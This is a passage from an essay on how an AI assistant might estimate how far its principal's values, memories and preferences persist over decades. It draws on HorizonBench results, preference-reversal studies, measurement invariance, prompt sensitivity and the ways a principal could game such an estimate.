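None of these studies asked a model to notice that someone had changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, first published in April 2026 and revised that November) does this with simulated people. Real conversations do not reveal when or why a preference changed, so the researchers first generated a sequence of preferences and life events for each of 360 imaginary users, then had language models write roughly six months of conversations to fit it. When an event changes a preference, the user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preference at that point, though later conversations sometimes express it.

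One user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she asks the assistant for comfort and likes being told stories. That autumn the restaurant has a fire and she wins a heritage award, and by November she prefers step-by-step plans. In December, the night before a radio debate, she asks for "a confidence jolt". The model chooses among five replies, including a three-step plan and a story of the kind she liked in September.

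The benchmark has 4,245 such questions. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent correctly, and ten models did worse than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Scores below chance are possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without seeing the history, which removed those with an obvious answer.

When a preference had changed, 29.2 per cent of the models' wrong answers picked the outdated one, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. All 25 models tested were above 25 per cent. The tendency was strong in conversations written by o3 (38.2 per cent) but nearly absent in those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (25.7 per cent) and Gemini 3 Flash (24.6 per cent). Gemini 3 Flash supplied more than half the questions.

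On average, models correctly answered only 27.9 per cent of questions about unchanged preferences and 25.1 per cent of questions about changed ones, so they mostly struggled to work out what the user liked in the first place.

Li and colleagues tested two newer models on a sample of 200 questions. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5 per cent. Giving them only the relevant conversations did not help, and the scores were 27.0 and 58.0 per cent. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the new preference, the scores rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. Both models were better at using a change they had been told about than at inferring one from an event.

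To check whether the events implied the new preferences, the researchers showed three people the old preference and the conversation about the event for 60 questions. The majority chose the intended new preference 86.7 per cent of the time. For these invented users, then, the events usually did imply the new preferences, and the models were wrong to miss them. But the users' preferences change in ways a language model judged natural, so the result is weaker evidence that a real restaurant owner would stop liking stories after a fire.

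Memory systems did not solve the problem. Systems that search a history for passages resembling the question tended to miss the event, because a conversation about a fire doesn't resemble a question about how to give encouragement. Li and colleagues also had the two newer models keep notes on each user and told them to record changed preferences and their causes. The models scored 21.5 and 42.0 per cent when working from these notes, lower than when they read the conversations. An assistant that summarises its conversations with its principal every few months to save space may lose the evidence that he has changed.

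### How often real preferences move

To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues collected data from 160 people over 13 weeks. At each of seven surveys, participants described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated, on a seven-point scale, six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six again at the next survey. Of 470 events that took place or were under way, 17.5 per cent were followed by marked change, meaning between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. The figure would have been 45.7 per cent with a cut-off of two points and 6.6 per cent with a cut-off of four.

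Some of this change would have happened without the events, since ratings also change because of error and mood. Ratings from before and after delayed or cancelled events could show how much, but the researchers left those events out of their estimate. The participants were also unusual, in that nearly all were under 40 and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training. A preference that changes in two weeks may also change back, as Kiley and Vaisey found many survey answers do.

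Even if the 17.5 per cent figure is accurate, an assistant has reason not to assume that a life event has changed its principal, because reporting a marked change would be wrong in about five cases out of six. By contrast, 59 per cent of HorizonBench questions concern a changed preference, so a model trained to do well on them might learn to see change too readily in real people.

### What an outdated picture does to the estimate

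A model that holds on to an old picture of its principal will overstate his connectedness. Suppose he has really kept a share $p$ of his early values. The model correctly recognises a share $s$ of those he has kept, and wrongly attributes to him a share $k$ of those he has lost. The share it reports as kept is then

$$\hat{C}=s\,p+k\,(1-p)$$

If the model recognises every value a man has kept but also credits him with four in ten of those he has lost, $s$ is 1 and $k$ is 0.4. For a man who has kept nine tenths of his values, it gives 0.94, which is close to the true figure. For a man who has kept one tenth, it gives 0.46. The error is largest for the people who have changed most, and they are the people for whom the estimate matters. In the calculation about the Russian's land, 0.46 is above the dividing line of 0.375, so an assistant that used it as the young man's weight would give the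 estate away. An assistant that used the true figure of 0.1 would keep it.

If the assistant has few letters from the young man and fills in his early views from what it knows of him at fifty, he will again seem to have changed less than he has. Models can also make him seem to have changed more than he has, because they exaggerate how closely attitudes go together. In Park's revision, the average correlation between people's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26, but in twins built from both interviews and surveys it was 0.38. If the landowner turns against land reform, a twin may infer that he has given up his other radical views.

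Ordinary mistakes also lower the estimate, because a value that the model misidentifies at fifty is counted as lost. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 54.8 per cent of HorizonBench's questions about unchanged preferences correctly, and chose the outdated reply in roughly 15 per cent of those about changed ones. If those rates applied to a man who had kept half his values, it would report about 0.35 instead of the correct 0.5. Averaged across the 25 models, the two rates were about 28 and 22 per cent, so a man who had kept all his values would score only six points higher than one who had kept none. These rates come from questions selected to be hard and would not apply to a real assistant. They do show that a model can underestimate connectedness overall even if its tendency to choose outdated preferences raises the estimate.

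If developers knew $s$ and $k$, they could correct the estimate by calculating $(\hat{C}-k)/(s-k)$. With Claude Opus 4.5's rates, this would turn 0.35 back into 0.5. With the average model's rates, the divisor would be 0.06, so an error of 0.03 in the estimate would become an error of 0.5 after correction.

### What validation would need

Nobody has measured $s$ and $k$ for real people over decades. The best available data come from long panel studies, in which the same people answer the same questions for many years. A developer could give a model someone's early answers and later evidence of another kind, such as messages or purchase records, but withhold the person's answers from a later round. The model would estimate how the person had changed, and the developer would compare the estimate with the withheld answers.

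Most people change little, so a model can predict their later answers well by repeating their earlier ones. A test of whether a model detects change should therefore require it to predict better than two simple rules: that nobody changes, and that everyone changes by the average for their age. The developer should also report results separately for the people who changed most, because they are few and an overall average will hide errors about them.

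The answers hidden from the model also contain error. If observed change has a reliability of 0.33, even a model that predicted every participant's true change perfectly would correlate with observed change at only about 0.57, the square root of 0.33. Researchers would need to question at least some of the panel twice within a few weeks, as Park and colleagues did, to tell whether a low correlation came from a weak model or from unreliable answers.

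A model's training data may also include the results of an old panel study. Zhang and Ma recommend using models whose training ended at a known date and testing them on later periods. Any correction would have to be checked in the population where the assistant will use it. Wang and colleagues point out that applying a correction from one sample to another requires further assumptions. A correction learned from American survey volunteers might not work for a different group, such as Russian landowners.

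Few panel studies contain the letters and conversations that an assistant would rely on. New studies could ask participants to share theirs and to answer regular surveys that the assistant never sees. These surveys would also reveal outdated or false entries in the assistant's memory. But a study that began today would need 25 years to cover the landowner's interval, and by then the model being tested would be long out of use. For now, a test over that length of time would have to use people who answered surveys decades ago and still have their old letters. Most of them will have lived those years without an assistant, so the results may not hold for someone who has talked to one throughout.

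## Whether the estimate depends on how the person is questioned

So far, the standard for a model has been how closely its answers match the person's own. But people can give conflicting answers within an hour to two questions about the same preference, so an assistant's estimate of connectedness may depend on which question it asked.

To pass the test of elicitation, two legitimate ways of drawing out the same states must give the same connectedness, within error. Suppose that procedures $m$ and $n$ both estimate how far the landowner has kept his values between twenty-five and fifty. They give $C_m$ and $C_n$, with standard errors $e_m$ and $e_n$. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, then about 95 per cent of the time

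$$|C_m-C_n|\le 2\sqrt{e_m^2+e_n^2}$$

With standard errors of 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.14, so estimates of 0.6 and 0.5 pass but 0.6 and 0.4 fail.

A procedure is legitimate if people would accept it as a way of measuring the state before they knew its results. Asking leading questions is not legitimate. The two procedures must also measure the same state. Free recall and recognition tests give very different figures for how much people remember, but they test different abilities, so the difference is not a failure of this kind.

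### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known failure involves simple bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 always priced the riskier bet higher when they had chosen the safer one.

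Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people use different methods for the two tasks. To set a price, people start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. A choice has no such starting point, so the odds matter more. Carelessness alone can't explain the pattern. When the researchers assumed that each task expressed the same preference with some rate of random error, no error rates fit the results.

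In a smaller experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money and answered everything three times. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with one of them. He chose the safer bet all three times, yet always put a higher price on the riskier one. He priced the safer bet at 400 points each time and the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. The experimenter reminded participants of their earlier answers before the third round, which must have encouraged consistency. Even so, repeating either task alone would never have revealed the conflict, because his answers were stable within each one. High reliability therefore doesn't show that an estimate passes the test.

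Economists were sceptical. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Slovic (1995) recounts in *The Construction of Preference* that Grether and Plott drew up thirteen possible objections, including that participants might behave oddly around psychologists. The preference reversals persisted when they used stronger incentives, let participants say they were indifferent and had economists run the sessions.

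A reversal could mean that people's preferences are circular (they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A), whatever the procedure. To test this, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Circular preferences accounted for only 10 per cent of the reversals. The rest came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, mostly because people overpriced the riskier bet.

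The same thing happens with preferences that look more like values. Slovic describes a study in which people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also put a price on each. In 41 per cent of cases, they chose the air but priced the computer higher. If those people felt the same 25 years later, an assistant that compared their early choices with their later prices would conclude that they had stopped putting clean air first.

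In another study, 67 per cent of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives, at a higher cost per life, over a cheaper one. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Tversky and his colleagues argued that the more important consideration has more influence when people choose than when they match quantities, partly because it gives them a reason they can defend.

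An assistant could easily make such a comparison by accident, because a young man's letters mostly record which side he took, while his later accounts as a landowner record what he was willing to pay.

### Preferences that people construct when asked

Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, instead of reading it off a "master list". He quotes Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler, who compare three views of preference to three baseball umpires. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic's evidence mostly supports the third view.

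If Slovic is right about a given preference, the landowner may have had no stored preference at twenty-five to keep. Suppose someone asks him at both ages how much he would give each year for a village school, and he says 300 roubles both times. He may have worked out each answer from scratch and had no view in between. In that case the second answer didn't come from the first, so the match is not itself a direct connection. But both answers may have come from something that did last, such as his sympathy for the peasants or his habit of giving away a tenth of his income. An estimator would do better to look for those lasting states by asking many different questions and seeing what the answers have in common.

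Slovic applies the idea to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. It fits the price of a school better than the young man's socialism, which he had thought about enough to sign away an estate. A person may be sure that the peasants should have the land without having decided how much comfort he would give up for it.

Asking a person about his values can also create a connection between his earlier and later selves. If an assistant asks a man of twenty-five to rank forty values, he may rank them for the first time, remember the ranking and live by it. The assistant would then have helped create some of the links it later measures. Slovic cites an earlier paper he wrote with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein, which compares people who design surveys of environmental values to architects rather than archaeologists, because they help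 build values rather than uncover existing ones.

Bad questions may obscure preferences that do exist. Goossens, writing about pension fund participants, suggests that people may be confused by some tasks, fail to understand them or not know their own preferences. Experiments that simulated markets eventually eliminated preference reversals through repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or the penalties may have taught them to construct consistent answers. It is hard to tell from the experiments which explanation is right. This method also would not work for a decision such as giving away an estate, which a person cannot practise repeatedly.

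### How far measures of one preference disagree

Researchers have measured people's willingness to take risks in hundreds of ways, so risk-taking is a good case for seeing how much methods disagree. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults in a day-long session. The measures included self-descriptions, games and lotteries, usually for real money, and questions about how often people did risky things such as taking drugs or gambling.

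If all 39 measures reflected the same preference, people who scored high on one should tend to score high on the others. The average correlation between self-descriptions and behavioural tasks was 0.06. Among the tasks themselves, it was only 0.08, so a person's behaviour in one task would barely help to predict their behaviour in another. Pedroni and colleagues (2017) compared six behavioural methods and found that both people's absolute levels of risk-taking and how they ranked against one another varied with the method.

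*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, well below the 0.5 that *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability of three uncertainty preference measures* cites as the minimum for measures meant to capture the same thing. Some types of measure were also more stable over time than others.

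| Type of measure | Reliability | Average correlation with measures of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Frequency of risky activities | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural task | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The average correlations between different types of measure were about 0.1 or lower. Measurement error explains little of this. Bagaïni and colleagues found that differences in reliability accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the correlations. The correction for error used earlier for retest correlations would raise a correlation of 0.1 between self-descriptions and tasks to $0.1/\sqrt{0.61\times 0.25}$, or about 0.26, which is still far from 1.

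The choice of measure would therefore affect how constant a person seemed. Even if nobody changed, scores on a typical behavioural task would correlate at only about 0.25 between occasions, compared with about 0.6 for self-descriptions. An assistant that relied on tasks and ignored their error would conclude that nearly everyone's attitude to risk had changed substantially. Riedl (2023) quotes a review by Daniel Friedman and colleagues, who asked, after almost seven decades of such research, whether "the failure to find stable results is the result".

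That may be too pessimistic about values. Self-descriptions agree with one another moderately well, and most research on values uses them. Measures of behavior can also disagree for reasons unrelated to preference. Bagaïni and colleagues note that a car owner has more opportunity to drive dangerously. Similarly, the young Russian had no estate to give away at twenty-five, so counting his gifts at the two ages would partly measure his inheritance.

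### Asking the same question at both ages

A natural reply is that an assistant needs only to use the same procedure at both ages, because any bias will then cancel. Suppose that a person's score at time $t$ is $x_t=\theta_t+b_t+\varepsilon_t$, where $\theta_t$ is his true level, $b_t$ is the bias of the procedure and $\varepsilon_t$ is random error. The measured change is

$$x_2-x_1=(\theta_2-\theta_1)+(b_2-b_1)+(\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1)$$

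If a man always overstates his generosity by two points, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are equal and cancel out when his answers are compared. This is a good reason not to compare a choice he makes at twenty-five with a price he gives at fifty. But the reply works only if the bias stays constant, and asking in the same words each time doesn't guarantee that.

The bias can change because the person changes. Many tasks that measure attitudes to risk also involve arithmetic. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* (Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig, 2023) reports small but consistent links between cognitive abilities and self-described tolerance for risk. In behavioural tasks, the link was zero on average but varied widely with how the task presented the choices. If a person's arithmetic gets worse with age, their choices in some tasks may wrongly suggest that their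 taste for risk has changed.

A procedure can also fail to detect the change that matters. Suppose that at both ages the landowner would rather pay for a village school than buy a new carriage. A choice task would show no change. But if he would have paid 900 roubles for the school at twenty-five and would pay only 300 at fifty, a pricing task would show that he had lost most of his enthusiasm for it. The two tasks would give different estimates of how much he has changed, even though each task is the same at both ages.

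### A higher standard of honesty

At forty, Ines, the teacher, rates her honesty at 8 out of 10, meaning that she doesn't tell lies. At forty-three she learns that a reference she wrote, in which every sentence was true, helped a bad teacher get a job. From then on she thinks it is dishonest to leave someone with a false impression. At forty-five she is as tactful and evasive as before, but it now bothers her, and she rates her honesty at 6.

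An assistant that compared the two ratings would report that Ines had become less honest, though only her standard has changed. Psychologists call this response shift. George Howard and colleagues described it in the late 1970s in studies of training courses, where the training changed how trainees understood the skill they were rating. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz, who study quality of life in illness, later distinguished changes in a person's internal standard, in their priorities, and in what they take a word to mean. Ines's case involves a change in standard and arguably a change in meaning.

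Response shift can also hide real change. If Ines had become two points more honest by her old standard, and her standard had also risen by two points, she would have rated herself 8 both times.

Researchers check for such problems by testing measurement invariance, which holds if people with the same true level of a trait would be expected to give the same answers at both times. In the usual model, the answer to question $j$ at time $t$ is

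$$x_{jt}=\tau_{jt}+\lambda_{jt}\theta_t+\varepsilon_{jt}$$

Here $\lambda_{jt}$ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and $\tau_{jt}$ is the answer expected when the trait is at zero. Researchers can compare average levels over time only if both stay the same. For Ines, $\tau$ has fallen by two points.

With data from many people, the model can detect when answers to one question change differently from answers to the others. If a group's ratings of "I am truthful" fall while their ratings of "I keep my promises" and "I return money I find" stay steady, the first statement probably means something different to them now. But if a stricter standard lowers all their ratings of honesty equally, the model can't distinguish that from a real decline in honesty. The model also describes groups, so it can't establish what happened to Ines.

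An assistant could ask her at forty-five to rate her forty-year-old self by her present standard. If she says 6, it can conclude her conduct hasn't changed. But her answer depends on her memory, and someone who wants to think she has improved may rate her younger self too harshly.

Anchoring vignettes, which Gary King and colleagues proposed in 2004 for comparing surveys across countries, rely less on memory. At both ages, Ines would rate the honesty of the same invented character, such as a man selling a house who answers every question truthfully but never mentions the damp. If her rating of him fell from 7 to 5, her standard has probably risen by about two points. An assistant can collect such ratings while a person is young, but it is too late to get early ones from a landowner who is already fifty.

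The new standard is a source of error to correct for, but it is also a change in Ines herself. She now believes something about honesty that she didn't believe at forty, and cares about something she used to overlook. Her honest conduct may still link her to her earlier self, even though her conception of honesty no longer does. An assistant should record the two separately instead of reporting a two-point fall in honesty.

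### Asking people how connected they feel

Asking the person directly would avoid the need to measure each link. In *Time Preference and Personal Identity* (2003), Shane Frederick had people rate from 0 to 100 how similar they expected to be to their present selves at various future times. In *On Intertemporal Selfishness* (2011), Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky asked people to think about characteristics such as their personality, beliefs, values and life goals, and then to rate how connected they were to the person they would be in a year, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same).

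One attraction is that each person decides which features matter most, so nobody else has to choose the weights. But an assistant can't see those weights. If two people both answer 70, one may be thinking mainly of his politics and the other of his temper.

The scales also measure something narrower than connectedness. Neither includes a question about what caused the resemblance, so a man who stopped being a socialist at thirty and became one again last spring could sincerely answer 100. The characteristics that Bartels and Urminsky list cover outlook and character but not memories.

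A person must also know both selves to compare them, and nobody observes both at once. The landowner relies on his memory of the young man, and may believe that he was always a moderate at heart. The young man could only guess what the landowner would be like. He thought that losing his ideals would amount to ceasing to exist, so he might have rated the connection between these two stages at 5, while the landowner might rate the same connection at 85 on the same scale.

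Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found a milder version of this disagreement in *The End of History Illusion* (2013), a set of studies with more than 19,000 people. Participants reported changing more over the past ten years than people ten years younger expected to change over the next ten. Thirty-year-olds looking ahead and forty-year-olds looking back were describing the same decade of life, so at least one group was wrong unless the two generations changed at different rates.

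Felt connectedness is still evidence of what a person believes about himself, and someone who reports a sudden break in his life may have noticed something that his records don't show. An assistant could include felt connectedness as one of several measures, but shouldn't judge the others by it.

### When a language model does the rating

If a language model reads the landowner's letters and rates how far his values have lasted, its instructions become part of the questioning. Melanie Sclar and colleagues, in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), changed only the layout of prompts, such as the spacing and punctuation between parts. On some tasks, this moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by as much as 76 percentage points. That model is now very old, and current ones may be much steadier. The problem was easy to see because those tasks had correct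 answers. There is no known correct answer for the landowner's connectedness, so a developer has to look for inconsistent ratings instead.

One check is to ask the model how much of a person's early values he has kept, and separately how much he has lost. If the model estimates that he has kept 70 per cent, it should estimate that he has lost 30 per cent. If it puts the loss at 50 per cent, the wording alone has moved the estimate by 20 percentage points. The model should also give the same rating whether it reads the early letters or the late ones first.

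The developer could also write twenty versions of the instructions and run each several times. If ratings differ more between versions than between repeated runs of the same version, the wording affects the ratings. Averaging across the versions would reduce this effect, but any bias common to all twenty would remain.

The wording of a person's question may also affect the estimate. The wife might ask the assistant whether her husband has abandoned his ideals, while he asks whether his thinking has matured. If the assistant passes these questions to the model unchanged, the couple may get different estimates from the same letters. It should use a fixed set of neutral instructions, whoever asks.

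### Several methods at once

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske suggested a systematic check in 1959. They measured several traits, each by several methods, and arranged all the correlations in a table they called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Suppose a developer estimates two kinds of link for 200 people, using both interviews and a model that reads their records. The figures are invented, and those in brackets are reliabilities.

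| | Memory, interview | Values, interview | Memory, records | Values, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, interview | (0.85) | | | |
| Values, interview | 0.55 | (0.80) | | |
| Memory, records | 0.45 | 0.15 | (0.75) | |
| Values, records | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 | (0.75) |

Two measures of the same link should agree, and by Campbell and Fiske's criteria they should also agree more than measures of different links that share a method. Here the interview and record scores correlate at 0.45 for memory and only 0.25 for values. Memory and values correlate at 0.55 when both scores come from interviews and at 0.60 when both come from records. So a person's scores depend more on the method than on the link. The model may be basing both ratings on a single overall estimate of how much each person has changed. The reliabilities look respectable, so they would not have revealed this problem.

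Agreement between methods means little unless the methods are reasonably independent. People can describe themselves too favorably on both of two questionnaires, and two prompts to the same model may differ only in wording. Two methods can also correlate well even if one consistently gives higher estimates, so the developer must compare the levels of the estimates too.

Combining methods can produce a more stable score. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor that represents what their 39 measures have in common. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components of human risk preference* reports that this factor had a retest reliability of 0.85 over six months, higher than that of any behavioural task. But the factor emerged from people's self-descriptions, and the tasks had little in common with those or with one another, so a combined score may be stable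 because one kind of method dominates it.

VoxEU's *Risk attitudes are context specific* recommends that researchers studying risk choose a procedure as similar as possible to the decision in question, and ideally use at least two to see how much the results differ. For the landowner, what he has given up for the peasants seems more relevant than how he rates equality on a scale. Other legitimate methods may still give different results, and the assistant should report those differences as part of its answer.

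Averaging the methods and reporting only the average's error would hide how much the methods disagree. Suppose that interviews put the landowner's connectedness at 0.62, his letters at 0.45 and his spending at 0.30, each with an independent standard error of 0.05. The average is about 0.46. If those errors were the only uncertainty, the average would have a standard error of 0.03 and would be nearly three standard errors above 0.375, the point at which the earlier calculation favours giving the land away. But the methods differ by far more than those errors would explain. If we treat them as a sample of the methods the assistant could have used, the standard error is 0.09, and the average is less than one standard error above 0.375.

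Even that figure is rough, because there are only three methods and nobody picked them at random. The assistant should give all three estimates and name the method behind each. Two of the three support the gift, but they are not independent, because they come from the interviews and the letters, which both consist of what the landowner has said about himself.

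## Whether the principal could game the estimate

So far the landowner's answers have differed between methods for honest reasons. Once he knows the assistant will use his answers to decide who gets his estate, he has a reason to choose them for their effect.

### Who gains from which error

Someone who wants authority over his later selves benefits if an assistant overstates how closely they are connected to him. If the young Russian's instructions bind the landowner he becomes only to the extent that the two are connected, the young man benefits from a high estimate and the landowner from a low one.

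A low estimate could also free the landowner from old debts and punishments. Parfit compared a convict who is only weakly connected to the criminal he once was to a sane accomplice, whose punishment depends on how involved he was. He thought weak connections may also weaken a promise, because it is plausible that people can bind only their present selves.

Promises made to a person work differently. A promise to help "you, and all your later selves" would survive any change in the person who received it. The Russian's wife made her promise only to the young man, so the landowner he became needs a high estimate to release her from it.

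| What the landowner wants at fifty | Error that helps him |
|---|---|
| To escape a promise he made at twenty-five | Too low |
| To reduce his punishment for an old crime | Too low |
| To give the young man's wishes less weight | Too low |
| To release his wife from her promise to the young man | Too high |

An assistant can use this conflict by applying the same estimate to every decision. The landowner then can't count as a different person from the young man when an old debt falls due and as the same person when he wants his land back. But this deters him only if the stakes are similar, since he would happily pay a small debt to keep an estate.

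### Lies, selective records and real changes

The landowner could lie, for example by claiming to remember an evening he has forgotten. He could also choose which records survive, without falsifying any. If he burns his early letters about land reform and keeps those about hunting with his brother-in-law, the young man will look as moderate as the landowner he became.

The young man can also select what he records. If he wants his wishes to count heavily when he is fifty, he can fill his diary with tastes and loyalties he is sure to keep, because they will match those of his older self.

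The landowner could also really change. He might reread the books of his youth until they convince him again, or memorize his old diaries. These cases are harder to judge because the estimate rises and something in him has also changed.

### Rehearsing the diaries

Suppose the assistant will let the landowner cancel the young man's instructions only if his connectedness to the young man is at least 0.5. It gives memory and intention a weight of 0.3 each and values a weight of 0.4. His true scores are 0.3 for memory, 0.3 for intention and 0.6 for values, since he has lost his socialism but kept most of his other attachments. His total is

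$$0.3(0.3)+0.3(0.3)+0.4(0.6)=0.42$$

He then spends a winter rehearsing his old diaries, and his memory score rises to 0.6:

$$0.3(0.6)+0.3(0.3)+0.4(0.6)=0.51$$

He can now cancel the gift.

The fact that the landowner did this for the score isn't enough to make it gaming. Suppose another man reads the same kind of diaries out of nostalgia and ends up with the same memories. If the nostalgic man's memories connect him to his youth, so do the landowner's. The landowner's motive explains why he opened the diaries, but not what his memories depend on. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues found that changing the story behind an example of AI influence, without changing its mathematics, can make the same influence seem objectionable or desirable.

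The principal's score partly measures how much he has studied his diary, because if he had studied a stranger's diary just as hard, he would have done just as well on questions about the stranger's life. The higher score might still be correct if memories that come from his own diary are real connections. Whether they are depends on which causes one accepts under the causal condition.

Even if all of them count, the new score is too high. Suppose the diary covers one in twenty of his experiences from that period, and rehearsal raises the share of those he remembers from 0.3 to 0.9. He still remembers 0.3 of the rest, so the true share rises only to

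$$0.05(0.9)+0.95(0.3)=0.33$$

His true total is then about 0.43, well below the threshold. He has created some real connections but has also gamed the estimate, because his memory score rose by 0.3 while his actual memory improved by only 0.03. The assistant could detect this by asking about events that appear only in other people's letters.

Suppose instead that he had a complete record of the period and rehearsed all of it, so that he really did remember 0.6 of his experiences. If such memories count as connections, the estimate of 0.51 would be correct and he would not have gamed it. His wife might still object that he shouldn't be able to take back the land by memorising his youth, but she would then be objecting to the rule, which lets memories make up for lost ideals.

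### Goodhart's law and strategic classification

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) describe a school that notices that pupils do better if their parents own many books. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads. They define gaming as gaining an unintended advantage by methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. That definition would include the landowner's selective bonfire.

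They model the problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule $f$ that gives 1 to those it accepts and −1 to those it rejects. The Contestant, whose features are $x$, can change them to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$, and chooses the $y$ with the highest value of

$$f(y)-c(x,y)$$

Acceptance raises his payoff by 2, so he will change his features only if changing them lowers his payoff by less than 2. The Jury wants to judge him correctly on his original features.

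Suppose a principal finds rehearsing worth the effort only if he needs to raise his total by less than 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, everyone whose true total is above 0.4 will get in, including the landowner at 0.42. If the assistant moves the threshold to 0.6, only people above 0.5 will find the effort worthwhile, so it will again accept the right people. But a man whose true total is 0.55 now has to rehearse as well. If he is too ill or too proud to do so, or doesn't know how the rule works, the assistant will reject him although he qualifies.

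Hardt and colleagues show that a Jury can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule if each set of features has its own cost, however the Contestant arrives at it. Without that restriction on costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can find even a rule that small adjustments can't improve.

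An assistant with a single threshold has the simpler problem of not knowing how hard it would be for the principal to game the estimate, or how much effort the result would be worth to him. Rehearsal is easy for someone who enjoys reading his diaries. An estate is worth far more effort than a small debt, so no single adjustment of the threshold suits both.

The model also settles the rehearsal case by assumption. The Jury is scored against the Contestant's original features, so the right figure for the landowner is 0.42 even if his memory really improves. That makes sense for unread books, but it would also make it an error to credit the landowner with a sincere recovery of his old ideals if he undertook it for the score.

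### How far people misrepresent themselves

Psychologists have measured faking on personality tests most often in job applicants. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) summarises earlier reviews, which found that scores rose when experimenters asked people to fake. The rise was 0.50 standard deviations when different groups were compared and 0.70 when the same people answered twice. Real applicants scored 0.30 to 0.70 standard deviations higher than non-applicants.

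*Testing personality in student selection* (Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer, 2025) compared the Big Five scores of the same 448 people before and during an admission exam for teacher training. Scores on all five traits were higher in the exam, by 0.19 standard deviations for agreeableness and more than 0.9 for emotional stability.

An assistant can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because people fake to different degrees. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* cites an estimate that 32 per cent of American job applicants exaggerate their good points. It is also hard to predict who will fake. In the admissions study, age, gender, intelligence, personality and motivation together explained less than 7 per cent of the variation in faking on any trait.

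Martínez and Salgado found that forced-choice questionnaires, which ask people to choose between statements that sound equally flattering, reduce faking but do not end it. For conscientiousness, the size of the effect ranged from 0.49 in one format to 1.27 in another. They would protect the assistant less well than an employer, because the landowner is trying to sound like, or unlike, one particular young man rather than trying to sound admirable. He also has that man's letters to copy from.

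People also present themselves differently to an AI. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one, people rated from 1 to 7 how analytically they approach tasks. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. If an employer had required a score above 6, 27 per cent of participants would have qualified only under AI assessment.

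They did this because they believed an AI values analysis over intuition. When the researchers asked people to consider why that belief might be wrong, they behaved the same way under AI and human assessment. So people adapt to what they think the assessor wants, and may guess wrongly.

This could distort the landowner's estimate even if he never means to deceive anyone. The young man wrote to his friends, but the landowner describes himself to an assistant he knows is assessing him. Goergen and colleagues also found, in an exploratory analysis, that people played down ethical and social considerations when they expected an AI rather than a human to assess them. If the landowner did the same, he would seem to have lost more of his concern for the peasants than he has.

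Behaviour has the same problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommender systems generally treat a click as a sign of what the user wants at that moment. A user who knows this can click on something, or ignore something he likes, to influence later recommendations.

Such a user only wants better recommendations. The landowner has much more to gain, and his reading history could mislead an assistant in the same way.

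### Feigned forgetting

A principal who wants a low estimate can claim to have forgotten. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) reports that 20 to 30 per cent of people who have committed violent crimes say they can't remember them. Rudolf Hess claimed at the start of the Nuremberg trials that he had no memory of his political activities before the war. The psychiatrists who examined him agreed that his amnesia was genuine. Some weeks later he realised that claiming amnesia prevented him from answering the charges, and told the tribunal he had made it up.

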